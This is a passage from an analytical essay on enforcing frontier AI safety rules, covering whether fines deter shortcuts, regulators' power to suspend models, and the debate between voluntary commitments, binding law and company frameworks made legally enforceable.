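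No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer for a safety breach by early December 2026. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but mainly over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The absence of safety fines is weak evidence about how safely companies have behaved, because the European enforcement powers are four months old, the New York law has not taken effect, and regulators are only beginning to request the evidence they would need.

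### Would these fines deter anyone?

A fine deters an offence only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from the offence. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with a turnover of $40 billion could gain $300 million by skipping a month of testing and releasing a model early.

| | Maximum fine | Expected fine if the chance of detection is 10% | Expected fine if it is 50% | Chance of detection needed to deter |
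|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | Impossible |
| European Union, 3% of turnover | $1,200 million | $120 million | $600 million | Above 25% |

Even if California caught every offence, it would have to prove more than 300 separate violations for the fines to exceed the gain. The European fine could deter the same shortcut if the AI Office discovered more than a quarter of cases and always imposed the maximum. But the amount depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so most fines would probably be below the maximum and the office would have to catch a larger share of offenders.

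Neither fine would be enough to deter the shortcut if it decided who won a race. If the gain were $5 billion, the fine would have to exceed 12.5 per cent of turnover even if detection were certain. Investors may value a lead at much more than that. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing expected to value it at more than $2 trillion. A shortcut that raised such a company's value by 1 per cent would be worth $20 billion to its owners. A discovered breach that lowered its value by 1 per cent would cost them the same amount, which is far more than the fine. Publicity from an evaluator or a regulator might therefore deter more than the official penalty, if investors thought carelessness was bad for business.

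The power to take a model off the market is stronger than either fine. If the illustrative developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the European Union, a suspension would cost it $8 billion in sales a year, and the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine after about eight weeks. A regulator can also suspend a model before the developer has collected the reward for being early. But the developer could still use its best models for its own research, and in a short race it might accept the lost sales, as it might accept exclusion from a trade club.

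California's penalty may still matter in smaller ways. It can exceed the cost of filing an incident report or publishing a document, and customers and other regulators would learn from a successful case that a company had broken a commitment.

### Voluntary rules, binding law or enforceable promises

Supporters of voluntary rules trust companies to police themselves. The signatories of the White House accord declared that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that earns public trust, and that they would keep their promises whether or not a law required it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. Trump is also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. Economists in the tradition of George Stigler similarly worry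 that industries tend to capture their regulators and use the rules against competitors. According to Lawfare, for instance, startups dispute that exemptions for companies with less than $500 million in revenue spare them the burden of compliance.

Voluntary rules are also easy to change when the science changes. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the company's February rewrite of the policy, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Mowshowitz sees the rewrite as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had given up a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. If a company abandons a promise once competition makes it hard to keep, its rivals have less reason to rely on the next one.

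Amodei favours binding law, arguing that voluntary action is not enough because nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. Under his plan, companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and regulators could block both releases and internal training. The plan would also require embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself without adequate control, and govern the overall pace of progress. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, and states could add stricter rules in most areas. A careful developer would not have to fall behind a careless one in the same country if the law covered both.

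Critics said that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thinks the country needs regulation as well as liability, but doubts that mandatory reports and audits will achieve much unless somebody explains how to stop companies from gaming them.

A limit on speed would be especially hard to enforce. The New Indian Express compares it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need access to the companies, which Amodei's evaluators are supposed to provide. Legislation can also be slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*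 compares political institutions with Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish its own policy framework on the pace of development in the meantime.

The third approach is to have companies write their own safety rules and have the law enforce them. Supporters argue that developers know better than legislators which precautions work, while governments can add the penalties that voluntary policies lack. GovAI notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on company policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, argues that policies of the form "if a model can do this, these safeguards must be in place" were always meant to lead to regulation,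 not to replace it. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law based on recent and pending state laws, an idea it called "reverse federalism".

California's approach is close to the scheme that Han and colleagues modelled, in which only developers that break a promise face punishment. In the model a developer can refuse to promise, whereas California obliges large developers to publish a framework. But the developer decides most of what the framework contains, and can change it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A higher penalty for breaking promises gives companies more reason to promise less, much as Barrett found that countries facing harsher penalties may negotiate easier targets.

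Companies have begun to separate what the law can enforce from what they say they aim to do. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. It keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Calvin called it weaker than Anthropic's main policy and said it contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Keeping two documents can be reasonable, since the legal definitions differ from the companies' own, but it also means that a company could abandon some of its most demanding promises without breaking the framework that California enforces.

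A law could limit this by setting minimum contents for every framework, including rules for models that a company uses only internally, and by letting companies promise more. Legislators would then have to decide the minimum, so they could not leave all the difficult technical judgements to the developers.
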